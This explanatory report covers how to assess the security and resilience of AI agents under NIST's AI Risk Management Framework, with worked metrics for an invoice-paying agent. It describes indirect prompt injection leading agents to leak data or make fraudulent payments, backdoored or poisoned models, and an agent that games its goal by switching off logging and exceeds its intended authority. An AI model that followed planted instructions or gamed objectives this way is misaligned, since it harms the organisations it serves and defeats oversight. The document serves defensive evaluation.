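# Assessing the Security and Resilience of AI Agents under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

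## What "secure and resilient" means, and what changes when the system is an agent

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 to help organisations that build, buy or run AI systems identify and manage the risks in them. Security and resilience together are one of the qualities NIST wants these organisations to look for in an AI system. They are harder to assess in an AI agent than in a program that only returns an answer. An agent plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human supervision, so a successful attack can result in a payment or a deleted file.

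NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's tolerance for risk. Under Map, the organisation works out what the system is for, where it will run and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them, which can include switching the system off. NIST prescribes no fixed order, though it expects most users to start with Map once some governance is in place.

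The framework is voluntary, and an organisation that uses it may choose among its categories. Version 1.0 still seems to be the only version. A notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026 read "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", and the online copy of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a similar notice in August. No revised text appears to have been published by December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which the security passages cover. The American Bankers Association and eight other groups urged the Commerce Department in February 2026 to preserve the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk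 management framework* (2026). The security wording will probably survive the revision, but this is an inference from the list of deletions the White House requested.

NIST's centre for testing AI systems, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, and ExecutiveGov uses the new name in reporting the centre's October guidance. The executive order of 29 September 2026, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence", so it implies no level of capability.

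### The two halves of the characteristic

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability form the base for the others. The characteristics can conflict, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, NIST considers a highly secure but unfair system undesirable.

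NIST calls an AI system secure if it can "maintain confidentiality, integrity, and availability through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". These three properties come from ordinary computer security. For an agent that handles a company's email, confidentiality means that the contents of the mailbox reach only people with a right to them. Integrity means that nobody alters the messages or the agent's own instructions without authority. Availability means that the agent works when the staff need it, so an agent that prevented leaks by refusing every request would not be secure.

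NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep its functions and structure through internal and external change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". It also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. An assessor therefore has to find out whether the system keeps working, what it does if it can't, and whether it recovers. Suppose the calendar service behind the email agent goes down. The agent would degrade safely if it carried on with its other work or stopped and reported the fault, but not if it made up a meeting time and sent it to a client.

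NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct", then writes that security includes resilience and adds protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. It also extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use". The two terms therefore overlap, and there is no clean rule that assigns attacks to one and accidents to the other. A test that includes an attacker can produce evidence about both if someone records what happens after an attack succeeds. A report that only counts blocked attacks leaves out recovery, which is part of both security and resilience.

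### What MEASURE 2.7 asks for

Each function breaks down into numbered subcategories, and the one for this characteristic is MEASURE 2.7. Its full text is that "AI system security and resilience", as identified in the MAP function, "are evaluated and documented". NIST specifies no method, metric or pass mark there. MEASURE 2.7 also lacks the conditions in MEASURE 2.6, the safety subcategory, under which an organisation evaluates regularly, demonstrates that the remaining risk stays within its tolerance, and shows that the system can fail safely. An organisation could therefore meet the wording of MEASURE 2.7 by documenting a thorough evaluation that found the agent highly vulnerable to attack. The response to that finding falls under the Manage function.

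Evaluation under MEASURE 2.7 starts from the risks that the organisation identified under Map, so if nobody noted that the agent reads mail from strangers, even a careful evaluation can miss the main way of attacking it. Other subcategories partly address this. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. MEASURE 1.3 involves independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, and MEASURE 2.3 calls for performance tests in conditions similar to deployment. NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, which are also voluntary.

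In an appendix, NIST acknowledged that the security guidance available in 2023 could not comprehensively address attacks on machine learning or the "complex attack surface" of AI systems. The common security concerns it listed were adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), and the theft of models or training data through interfaces that outsiders can query. These concerns all fit a model that takes an input and returns an output, but an agent also acts on its input.

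### The parts of an agent

CAISI gave a working description of agents in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice of 8 January that asked industry and researchers how to secure them. CAISI describes an agent system as having at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some choice in how to use them. The system may contain several sub-agents with software to coordinate them, and it may run with little or no human oversight. CAISI limited the request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. This excludes ordinary chatbots, which differ from agents, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, in that they work by interacting with a user.

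The model itself only produces text. The scaffold gives it the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and the results so far. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating until the task is finished or something stops it. A tool can be anything the scaffold is able to run for the model. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) summarises a report by the network company Cisco, which describes assistants that connect to ticketing systems, source code, chat platforms and cloud dashboards, and in some cases can query internal databases and propose changes to code.

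Memory is the record the scaffold carries between steps and sometimes between sessions. It gives an attacker more than one chance. Cisco tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks spread over a long conversation succeeded up to 92 percent of the time. Cisco sells security products, and its attackers talked to the models directly, so the figure is a reason to test long sessions but doesn't show how a particular agent would fare.

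Permissions determine which of an agent's tool requests go through. Agents frequently get these permissions by running on shared credentials or a person's own, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and then nobody can tell afterwards what acted, for whom and with what authority. The principles, which NIST staff and a co-author published in October 2026, would give each agent its own identity and keep what it is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try.

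### How a planted instruction becomes an action

Suppose an employee has an agent that can read her mailbox, search the company's files and send mail. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One is from a stranger and contains a passage telling the agent to find a certain kind of document and forward it to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an agent reads that the agent may treat as coming from its user.

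The scaffold calls the mail tool and adds the text of every message to what the model reads next, which is the weak point. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that a large language model processes the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as one stream of tokens (the fragments of text it works on), with no reliable way to mark some of them as commands and others as data. So the model's next output may be a request to search the files. The scaffold checks whether the agent may do that and approves the request, because the employee is allowed to search them. A request to send mail then passes the same check, the document leaves the company, and the employee gets her summary.

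At that point the agent has been pursuing the stranger's goal, which is called agent hijacking. The stranger stole no password and exploited no flaw in the mail program, and every permission check worked as designed. Security engineers have long called this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. NIST's definition of security barely covers this case, because the agent was authorised to access the files and only its use of that access was unauthorised.

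The extent of the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Help Net Security cites the researcher Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside a "lethal trifecta", because a single injected prompt can then be enough to extract data. Meta turned this into a rule of thumb that an agent may have two of the three on its own but needs a human in the loop to have all three. Real cases closely resemble the email example. In one, which Help Net Security also takes from Cisco's report, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with hidden instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent connected to GitHub read the report and leaked data from private repositories.

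This doesn't happen every time, because a model may ignore the planted text, the scaffold may filter it out, or a person may refuse to approve the outgoing message. An assessor has to measure the share of attempts that succeed for a particular agent with particular tools. Resilience also involves reversing an agent's unwanted actions, and CAISI asked in its notice how far organisations can already do this. An organisation may be able to restore a changed file, but it cannot take back an email that has been sent.

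### Three sources of risk

Hijacking falls under adversarial data, one of three sources of risk that CAISI named in January 2026. Adversarial data can reach a model while it is running, as in the email, or earlier, during training. NIST is drafting a common vocabulary for attacks of this kind. On 9 November, it opened a draft taxonomy for comment that focuses on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately (NIST, 2026).

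The next source is the insecure model. Somebody has built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, and the deploying organisation installs the model without knowing. CAISI classified data poisoning inconsistently. The notice lists it under adversarial attacks, while NIST's press release for the notice, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, gives poisoned models as its example of insecure ones. The press release's classification is probably more useful for a company that buys its model, because such a company usually can't inspect the training data, and poisoned and deliberately backdoored models both reach it with a hidden fault. An assessor's write-up should state which heading covers poisoning, so that readers can tell whether anyone checked for it.

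CAISI's request was about new risks, so it reasonably set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. An assessor has to include them because MEASURE 2.7 applies to the whole AI system. For example, no test of the model would have caught the compromised release of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach their language models. According to Help Net Security, the release was available for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times.

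The remaining source involves no attacker. CAISI describes it as the risk that the behaviour of an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives or show "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent with administrator permissions that is told to reduce the number of error alerts on a company's servers might turn off the logging that produces them. The count would fall to zero, but the company would no longer be able to see an intruder.

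### Harm without an attacker

It is hard to say whether that counts as a security failure, because NIST's definition refers to mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use, and it is unclear what was unauthorised here. The permission system allowed the action. The administrator would never have agreed to it, but she hadn't written that down, and most of what people want from an agent goes unwritten. When an agent does its assigned job badly, somebody may have to decide afterwards whether its actions were authorised, whereas with a thief that is clear before anything happens.

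The resilience half helps a little, since NIST describes resilience as keeping functions through "internal and external change", and a model's odd choice of method might count as an internal change. But the system that should withstand the event is also its cause. Assessors could instead move the whole problem to the characteristic "safe" and test it under MEASURE 2.6, but NIST defines safety in terms of danger to human life, health, property or the environment, and an agent that copies customer records to the wrong place may not obviously endanger any of those.

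In its January notice, CAISI classified risks by their effect, so any risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability is a security risk, whoever or whatever causes it. This approach has the merit of covering a leaked file even when no attacker was involved. However, it is an interpretation of the framework offered in a request for comments, and NIST hasn't changed the 2023 text to match.

Later federal work on incidents tends to separate the two kinds of case. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued practices for agents that take uninstructed actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes these incidents, in which the system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which it is the target. A hijacked agent doesn't fall into the new category because it was following an attacker's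 instructions. NIST is also considering a two-part update of its main incident response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The January notice and the later documents do not really conflict. The people who respond to a break-in may need different instructions from those who respond to an agent that went beyond its task, even if the same evaluation should cover both events beforehand. The broader reading seems better for that evaluation, mainly because the usual tests can miss an agent that goes beyond its task. A test for hijacking starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. The agent that switched off the logs falls outside such a model, and it could pass every hijacking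 test without anyone learning that it would switch them off. Because the framework is voluntary, an organisation can still treat this risk as a safety matter, but its MEASURE 2.7 record should then point to where the testing took place.

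## How security and resilience are expressed in numbers

MEASURE 2.7 specifies no metric, so assessors choose their own. Most common metrics are simple ratios, which readers can easily misunderstand if assessors don't say what they counted and how many trials they ran.

An invented example shows how they work. A company has an agent that reads the invoices its suppliers send by email, checks them against orders and pays them. An attacker can send an invoice with hidden instructions, either to have money paid into his own account or to learn the home address of a supplier. The main measures for such an agent are these:

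| Measure | Formula | Half it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate per attempt | successful attempts ÷ all attempts | Security |
| Attack success rate per task | tasks with at least one successful attempt ÷ tasks attacked | Security |
| Utility without attack | tasks completed correctly ÷ tasks set, with no attacker | Baseline for both |
| Utility under attack | tasks completed correctly during attacks ÷ tasks attacked | Both |
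| False alarm rate of a defence | legitimate items blocked ÷ all legitimate items | Security (availability) |
| Share of performance kept | success rate with a fault ÷ success rate without it | Resilience |
| Time to detect | time of detection − time the harm began | Both |
| Time to contain | time the harm stopped − time of detection | Both |
| Share of harmful actions reversed | harmful actions undone ÷ all harmful actions | Mainly resilience |

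Detection and containment inform both halves, which overlap in the response to attacks.

### Counting successful attacks

Suppose testers plant instructions in 40 invoices and have the agent process each invoice five times, which makes 200 attempts. If three attempts succeed, the attack success rate per attempt is 3/200, or 1.5%. The rate per task is the share of invoices on which at least one attempt succeeded. It is 3/40, or 7.5%, if the three successes were on different invoices, and 1/40, or 2.5%, if they were all on the same one.

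More attempts per invoice can only raise the rate per task, so that rate means little unless the assessor also reports the number of attempts. The same problem arises in ordinary capability tests that use pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k tries. *Best Practice* (2026) warns that the number of attempts affects such scores. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

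The assessor also has to define a successful attack. If a hijacked agent asks the bank to pay the attacker and the bank's payment limit stops the transfer, the attack has worked on the agent but the company has lost nothing. Counting requests measures how easily the model is misled, while counting completed transfers measures how well the whole system protects the money. Completed transfers matter more because MEASURE 2.7 applies to the system, but requests are worth recording too because somebody may later raise the limit.

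### The cost to legitimate work

Assessors also measure utility, because an agent can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every invoice. Suppose the agent handles 80 of 100 ordinary invoices correctly, but only 72 of 100 when the invoices contain planted instructions. Its utility is 80% without attack and 72% under attack. The attack reduced the agent's availability by eight percentage points, whether or not the attacker obtained money or an address.

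Sometimes the agent pays the right supplier the right amount and also sends the attacker an address. If the assessor counts that as a completed task, utility under attack can be high in some of the worst runs. She can count such runs as completed or not, but she has to state which she chose.

A defence can also disrupt legitimate work. Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a month, ten of them malicious, and adds a filter that catches 90% of malicious invoices and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. The filter blocks nine malicious invoices and about 200 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked invoice in 23 is an attack. Even with a false alarm rate of 2%, staff check about 22 harmless invoices for each malicious one and may start to approve them without reading them. An assessor should therefore estimate the number of alarms in a normal month as well as the false alarm rate.

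### Faults, detection and repair

Now suppose the order database goes down and the agent can no longer check invoices against it. Task success falls from 80% to 60%, so the agent keeps 60/80, or 75%, of its performance. An agent that fell from 40% to 30% would also keep 75% but would be much less useful, so a report needs to include the success rates before and after the failure as well as the ratio.

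The ratio is also less certain than either rate. If the testers used a separate sample of 100 invoices in each condition, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 62% to 90%. Using the same invoices in both conditions would usually narrow the interval.

The share of performance kept doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure either. With the database down, the agent fails on 40 invoices in 100. It might hold all 40 for a person to check, which is close to what NIST means by degrading safely, or it might pay them unchecked. It would score 75% in both cases. An assessor can tell them apart by counting the failures in which the agent stopped and reported the problem.

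The remaining measures cover what happens after something harmful occurs. Suppose the agent pays a fraudulent invoice at 9:00, an alert reaches the finance team at 9:40, and the team cuts off the agent's access to the bank at 10:10. The time to detect is 40 minutes and the time to contain is 30. The time to contain would be 70 minutes if measured from the first payment, so reports have to state the starting point. At six invoices an hour, the agent could have made about seven more payments before the team stopped it.

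Averages of these times can mislead because they leave out undetected incidents. If a team stages ten incidents and detects eight, the average time to detect covers only those eight, which makes detection look better than it was. The team can still take the median of all ten by counting the two missed incidents as the longest. It should also report how many it missed.

For reversal, suppose staff trace ten harmful actions to the agent: nine wrong entries in the company's accounts and one fraudulent payment of $20,000. They correct the entries but can't recover the money. The share reversed is 90% by count and close to zero by value.

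### How certain a measured rate is

Three successes in 200 attempts don't establish that the true rate is 1.5%. The testers could easily have seen one success or six. A confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit the result, and a 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For a small count, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

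Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.015 and n = 200, the interval is about 0.5% to 4.3%, so the agent could be roughly three times as vulnerable as the observed rate of 1.5% implies.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.2% to 3.2% for the same test. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals with Fewer than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues that CLT-based methods suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually underestimate uncertainty, often dramatically, on small, specialised benchmarks. Attack tests on a particular company's agent will often be small and specialised.

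An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without a success still allow a rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit at that confidence level after n trials without a success is about 3/n, so an assessor needs about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

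### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one invoice. If each attempt independently had a 1.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. Replacing 1.5% with the lower and upper ends of the Wilson interval gives probabilities of about 40% and 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the true figure lower or higher. Suppose that 1.5% of possible wordings always work on this agent and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording blindly and sends it 100 times still has only a 1.5% chance of success. But an attacker who sees that an attempt has failed can change the wording, so his later attempts may be likelier to succeed than his first, and NIST's testing centre has found that repeated attempts raise success against agents. Staff may also notice a strange invoice and block the sender.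 The 78% is a reason not to take comfort from a low rate per attempt, but it isn't a forecast. (For legitimate work the worry is reversed, and a measure called pass^k gives the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs.)

Dependence between attempts also widens the confidence interval. The 200 attempts on the invoice agent were five runs on each of 40 invoices, and runs on the same invoice tend to have the same outcome. If the correlation between them were 0.5, a standard correction from survey sampling would treat the 200 attempts as about 67 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.3% to 8%. Repeating the same few attacks many times increases n but adds little evidence about other attacks.

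*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, treats this problem statistically. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of test items, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. For the invoice agent, benchmark accuracy would be its rate on the 40 planted instructions, and generalized accuracy would be its rate on all instructions of that kind.

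Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different confidence intervals. Benchmark accuracy describes a fixed set of items, so its only uncertainty comes from the agent's inconsistency between runs. Generalized accuracy extends to similar items, which adds uncertainty from the choice of the benchmark's items. Evaluators commonly average the scores and divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this produces intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. They are valid for generalized accuracy, though more trials per item can narrow them. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ on similar items remains weak.

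Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates both the difficulty of each item and the ability of each system. A simple version for attacks would be log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b, where p is the chance that a given instruction works, a is the agent's overall susceptibility, and b is how much more or less effective that instruction is than the average one. The model treats the values of b as random draws from a bell curve. They tested GLMMs on 22 large language models and three question-answering benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simpler methods and had narrower intervals, but GLMMs require more assumptions about the data.

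A GLMM also divides the variation in results into differences between items and inconsistency on the same item. In one comparison from NIST, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The same division would help with the invoice agent. The company can look for what the successful wordings have in common if a few work every time, but blocking particular wordings won't help much if every one works occasionally.

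However, this is difficult to apply to security for two reasons. Only three successes provide very little data for estimating 40 separate effects. More fundamentally, generalized accuracy treats the test items as representative of a larger population, but an attacker looks for the items in that population that work best. A narrow interval around the average attack's success rate may therefore be of little use in predicting how well the attack a company eventually faces will work.

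### Defining and reporting the claim

NIST's advice on what to write down is in NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version seems to have appeared by December. In July, the International Network still linked to the draft, and the centre's draft of November, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces, is on a different kind of evaluation. Others already treat AI 800-2 as a reference. The Canadian government department ISED, for example, cites it as a source of best practice on disclosure in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

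*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should first record how they will use the result and what capability or property they mean to measure. They should also record whether the benchmark measures that property directly or is only a proxy for it. This addresses a problem NIST notes elsewhere, that claims about what an AI system can do often don't match what the benchmark measured. For example, "the agent resists prompt injection" would claim more than was measured if the testers had only tried 40 instructions in English.

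CAISI also wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond the scope of the test. Evaluators might therefore report that, with the payment limit switched off, the invoice agent leaked an address or requested a fraudulent payment in 3 of 200 attempts, made up of 40 instructions run five times each. They would add the interval and explain how they accounted for the repeated runs. Because the instructions were written in advance, the evaluators would not give a rate for attackers who adapt.

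Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asks NIST to make repetition a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. The comment argues that average accuracy can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time. An organisation can work around the first agent's weaknesses, but not easily around the second's. Repetition is still needed when a model's randomness control is set to zero because, as the International Network points out, outputs still vary for reasons such as how the provider groups requests.

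The International Network also says that evaluators who adjust a system during testing should report the final result on separate items they haven't used for tuning. It calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's full capability. The same reasoning is particularly important for defences. If the company tunes its invoice filter on all 40 planted instructions and then measures it on those 40, the result will probably look better than the filter's performance on new ones. The Network also asks evaluators to keep full logs, record whether safeguards were on, and compare a sample of any automatic grading with human judgements.

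Much of this advice comes from capability testing, where no one is trying to make the system fail. CAISI's draft covers agent systems but focuses on capabilities, though CAISI notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The International Network excludes both red-team tests and agent evaluations from the scope of its document, though it expects many of its practices to apply to agents. The advice on claims, repetition and uncertainty transfers well to security testing, but neither document seems to settle how to choose the attacks, and that choice can change the rate far more than the choice of interval.

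### Severity

A success rate counts every success equally. Suppose the three successes against the invoice agent were two leaked addresses and one fraudulent payment of $20,000, and the company puts the loss from a leaked address at $50. A rival agent, tested in the same way, leaked ten addresses and made no fraudulent payments. The rates are 1.5% and 5%, so the invoice agent looks more secure. To weight the results by loss, the assessor adds up the losses and divides by the number of attempts:

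- The invoice agent: (2 × $50 + 1 × $20,000) ÷ 200 = $100.50 per attempt
- The rival: (10 × $50) ÷ 200 = $2.50 per attempt

The ranking has reversed, and the rival now looks about 40 times better. This depends on the dollar value assigned to a leaked address, which is hard to set. If each leak cost more than $2,500, the rival would be worse again. For a supplier hiding from a violent former partner, $50 is far too low, and it's doubtful any sum would be right.

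The evidence for the new ranking is also thin, because it rests on a difference of one fraudulent payment. The 95% interval for one success in 200 attempts is about 0.1% to 2.8%, and no successes in 200 is still consistent with a rate as high as about 1.5%. So the test hasn't shown that the rival is less likely to make fraudulent payments. The company would learn more from a separate test of several hundred attempts aimed only at payment than from refining the formula. It should also report the two kinds of harm separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

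Princeton University researchers raise the same problem with accuracy scores, which count a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database as equal failures. They ask NIST to recommend that evaluators report worst-case outcomes and the spread of severity along with averages. The draft already lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risk assessments. To find how serious failures were, the researchers had a language model check full records of agents' actions against rules set in advance. On a customer service benchmark, the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

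NIST doesn't appear to have a settled method for weighting different kinds of results. In November 2025, it was still exploring how to weight the indicators in CoRIx, the scoring method for the ARIA 0.1 pilot evaluation, and how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final score.

### Whether any threshold is agreed

None of these measures seems to have an agreed threshold. AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 mainly cover how to measure and report, and like MEASURE 2.7, they do not specify how much risk is acceptable. The 95% confidence level is a convention about the strength of evidence, so an agent with a very low success rate can still have a very narrow 95% interval. For containment, National Law Review describes one of the October 2026 incident practices as building mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", and each organisation would have to decide how many minutes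 "rapidly" allows.

The Princeton University researchers suggest that AI evaluations could inform deployment in a similar way to aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets for each category of consequence before it enters service. NIST has so far favoured assessments that organisations design for themselves. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building assessments of AI systems, including agents, around an organisation's own objectives. The AI RMF likewise lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so two companies can accept very different success rates and both follow the framework.

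A company can still work out a threshold from the loss it will tolerate. Suppose it accepts an average loss of $1,000 a month from fraudulent payments, expects 50 attempts a month and would lose $20,000 from each attempt that succeeds. The highest acceptable success rate is 1,000 ÷ (50 × 20,000), or 0.1%. The test with one fraudulent payment in 200 attempts can't show that the agent meets this threshold. About 3,000 independent attempts without a fraudulent payment would show it at 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those in the test and only if the estimate of 50 attempts a month is about right.

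## Reviewing documents and security controls

Before anyone attacks a company's invoice agent, an assessor can learn a good deal about it by reading its settings, questioning the people who run it and testing its safeguards one at a time. Auditors have long checked ordinary computer systems this way, and NIST is basing much of its guidance for agents on that practice.

### Examine, interview and test

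NIST SP 800-53A describes how to assess the controls in SP 800-53, a large catalogue of safeguards for information systems. Assessors use three methods. They examine items such as policies, configuration files and logs, interview people who run the system or are responsible for it, and test safeguards by operating them under set conditions and comparing their actual and expected behavior. For each part of a control, they record a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". They also decide how thoroughly to check and how much to cover, since checking five of an agent's permissions provides less evidence than checking all fifty.

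Least privilege is probably the most important control for an agent that can pay people. It gives a user, or a program acting for a user, only the access needed for the assigned task. The invoice agent needs to read the invoice mailbox and the order database, and to pay suppliers the company has already approved, up to a limit. It does not need to see suppliers' home addresses or add new payees.

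The assessor first examines the company's access policy, which matches this description, and then the agent's actual permissions, which are wider. The agent's database account can open the full supplier record, including home addresses, because an engineer copied a human clerk's permissions. The bank's log also shows that the agent added two payees in the spring. The assessor records both findings as "other than satisfied".

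Interviews explain the second one. The finance manager believes she approves every new permission. The engineer says he switched on payee creation while the company was moving to a new accounting system, and nobody told him to switch it off. The assessor also asks who would cut off the agent's access to the bank on a Sunday, and gets two different names. People tend to describe the procedure they are meant to follow, so the assessor checks their answers against the logs where she can.

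Once the company has corrected the permissions, the assessor tests them. She uses the agent's credentials to send requests straight to the bank and the database, bypassing the model. She tries to pay a dollar over the limit, pay an unapproved account, add a payee and view a supplier's home address, and each request should fail. A few attempts are enough because a permission check normally gives the same answer every time, whereas establishing a low attack success rate takes thousands. She repeats the requests through every tool the agent has, because a reporting tool added later may reach the supplier records with its own, wider permissions. NIST's incident practices of October 2026, quoted in National Law Review, encourage this thoroughness by advising organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

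### What a satisfied finding is worth

If every finding is now "satisfied", the company knows that the safeguards exist, that somebody is responsible for them and that they blocked the requests the assessor tried. It may also be able to limit some losses. For example, a $60,000 daily cap on the agent's bank transfers prevents a hijacked agent from paying out more than that in a day, whatever the attacker's instructions, but only if the bank enforces the cap and the agent can't raise it. A low attack success rate can't set such a limit.

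The review shows much less about payments below the ceiling. The agent must be able to pay approved suppliers, and an attacker may be one of them. The attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice that leads the agent to pay $19,000 for a $1,900 order. The access policy would allow this payment because the account and amount are permitted and the agent is authorized to pay. Whether the agent would follow the instruction depends on how the model behaves, which reviewers cannot determine by reading the policy.

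The same is true of a filter for malicious invoices. The assessor can establish that the company has installed one, that a named team owns it and that the team checks its alerts every week, but she cannot tell from this what share of malicious invoices the filter catches. She can run a few known examples through it to confirm that it is switched on, but this does not show whether it will catch the new ones an attacker will write.

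### NIST's guidance for assessors

Six NIST publications and projects are relevant to reviewing the invoice agent. As of December 2026, only the two oldest were finished, and NIST wrote neither mainly for agents.

| Publication or project | Status in December 2026 | What an assessor would produce |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF Playbook, actions for MEASURE 2.7 | In use since 2023 | Security metrics, red-team records, evidence of supplier audits |
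| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final since July 2024 | A threat assessment, red-team results, a rate of follow-up on past recommendations |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft; no later draft apparent | The state of each cybersecurity outcome, in order of priority |
| Control overlays for agents | Proposed; none released | Findings on a set list of controls, once NIST releases one |
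| Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper and summary of comments | Nothing prescribed yet |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note of April 2026, with no date for a draft | Nothing prescribed yet |

NIST's Playbook suggestions for MEASURE 2.7 are mostly about testing. NIST proposes that organisations track how often anomalous events occur, how long the system is down, how fast staff respond to incidents and how long an attacker needs to get past a defence. It also recommends red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and asks organisations to document the conditions as well as the results. The suggestions about review mainly concern suppliers. NIST recommends that organisations verify that their third parties undergo security audits, and it treats a supplier's failure to provide security information as a possible warning sign. For the invoice agent, the assessor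 would ask for audit reports from the model's developer and the filter's vendor.

The Generative AI Profile applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. Several of its actions for MEASURE 2.7 concern the origin of content, such as watermarks, and are of little use for an agent that pays bills. The more relevant actions include assessing threats such as backdoors and compromised software components, red-teaming for prompt injection, and verifying that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) hasn't weakened the safeguards. The profile also suggests measuring the rate at which an organisation implements recommendations from its security checks. If last year's review of the invoice agent made ten recommendations and the company has carried out six, the rate is 60%. An assessor can calculate this from documents alone, and may learn more about the company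 from it than from reading another policy. But the rate counts all recommendations equally, and the four outstanding ones could be the most important.

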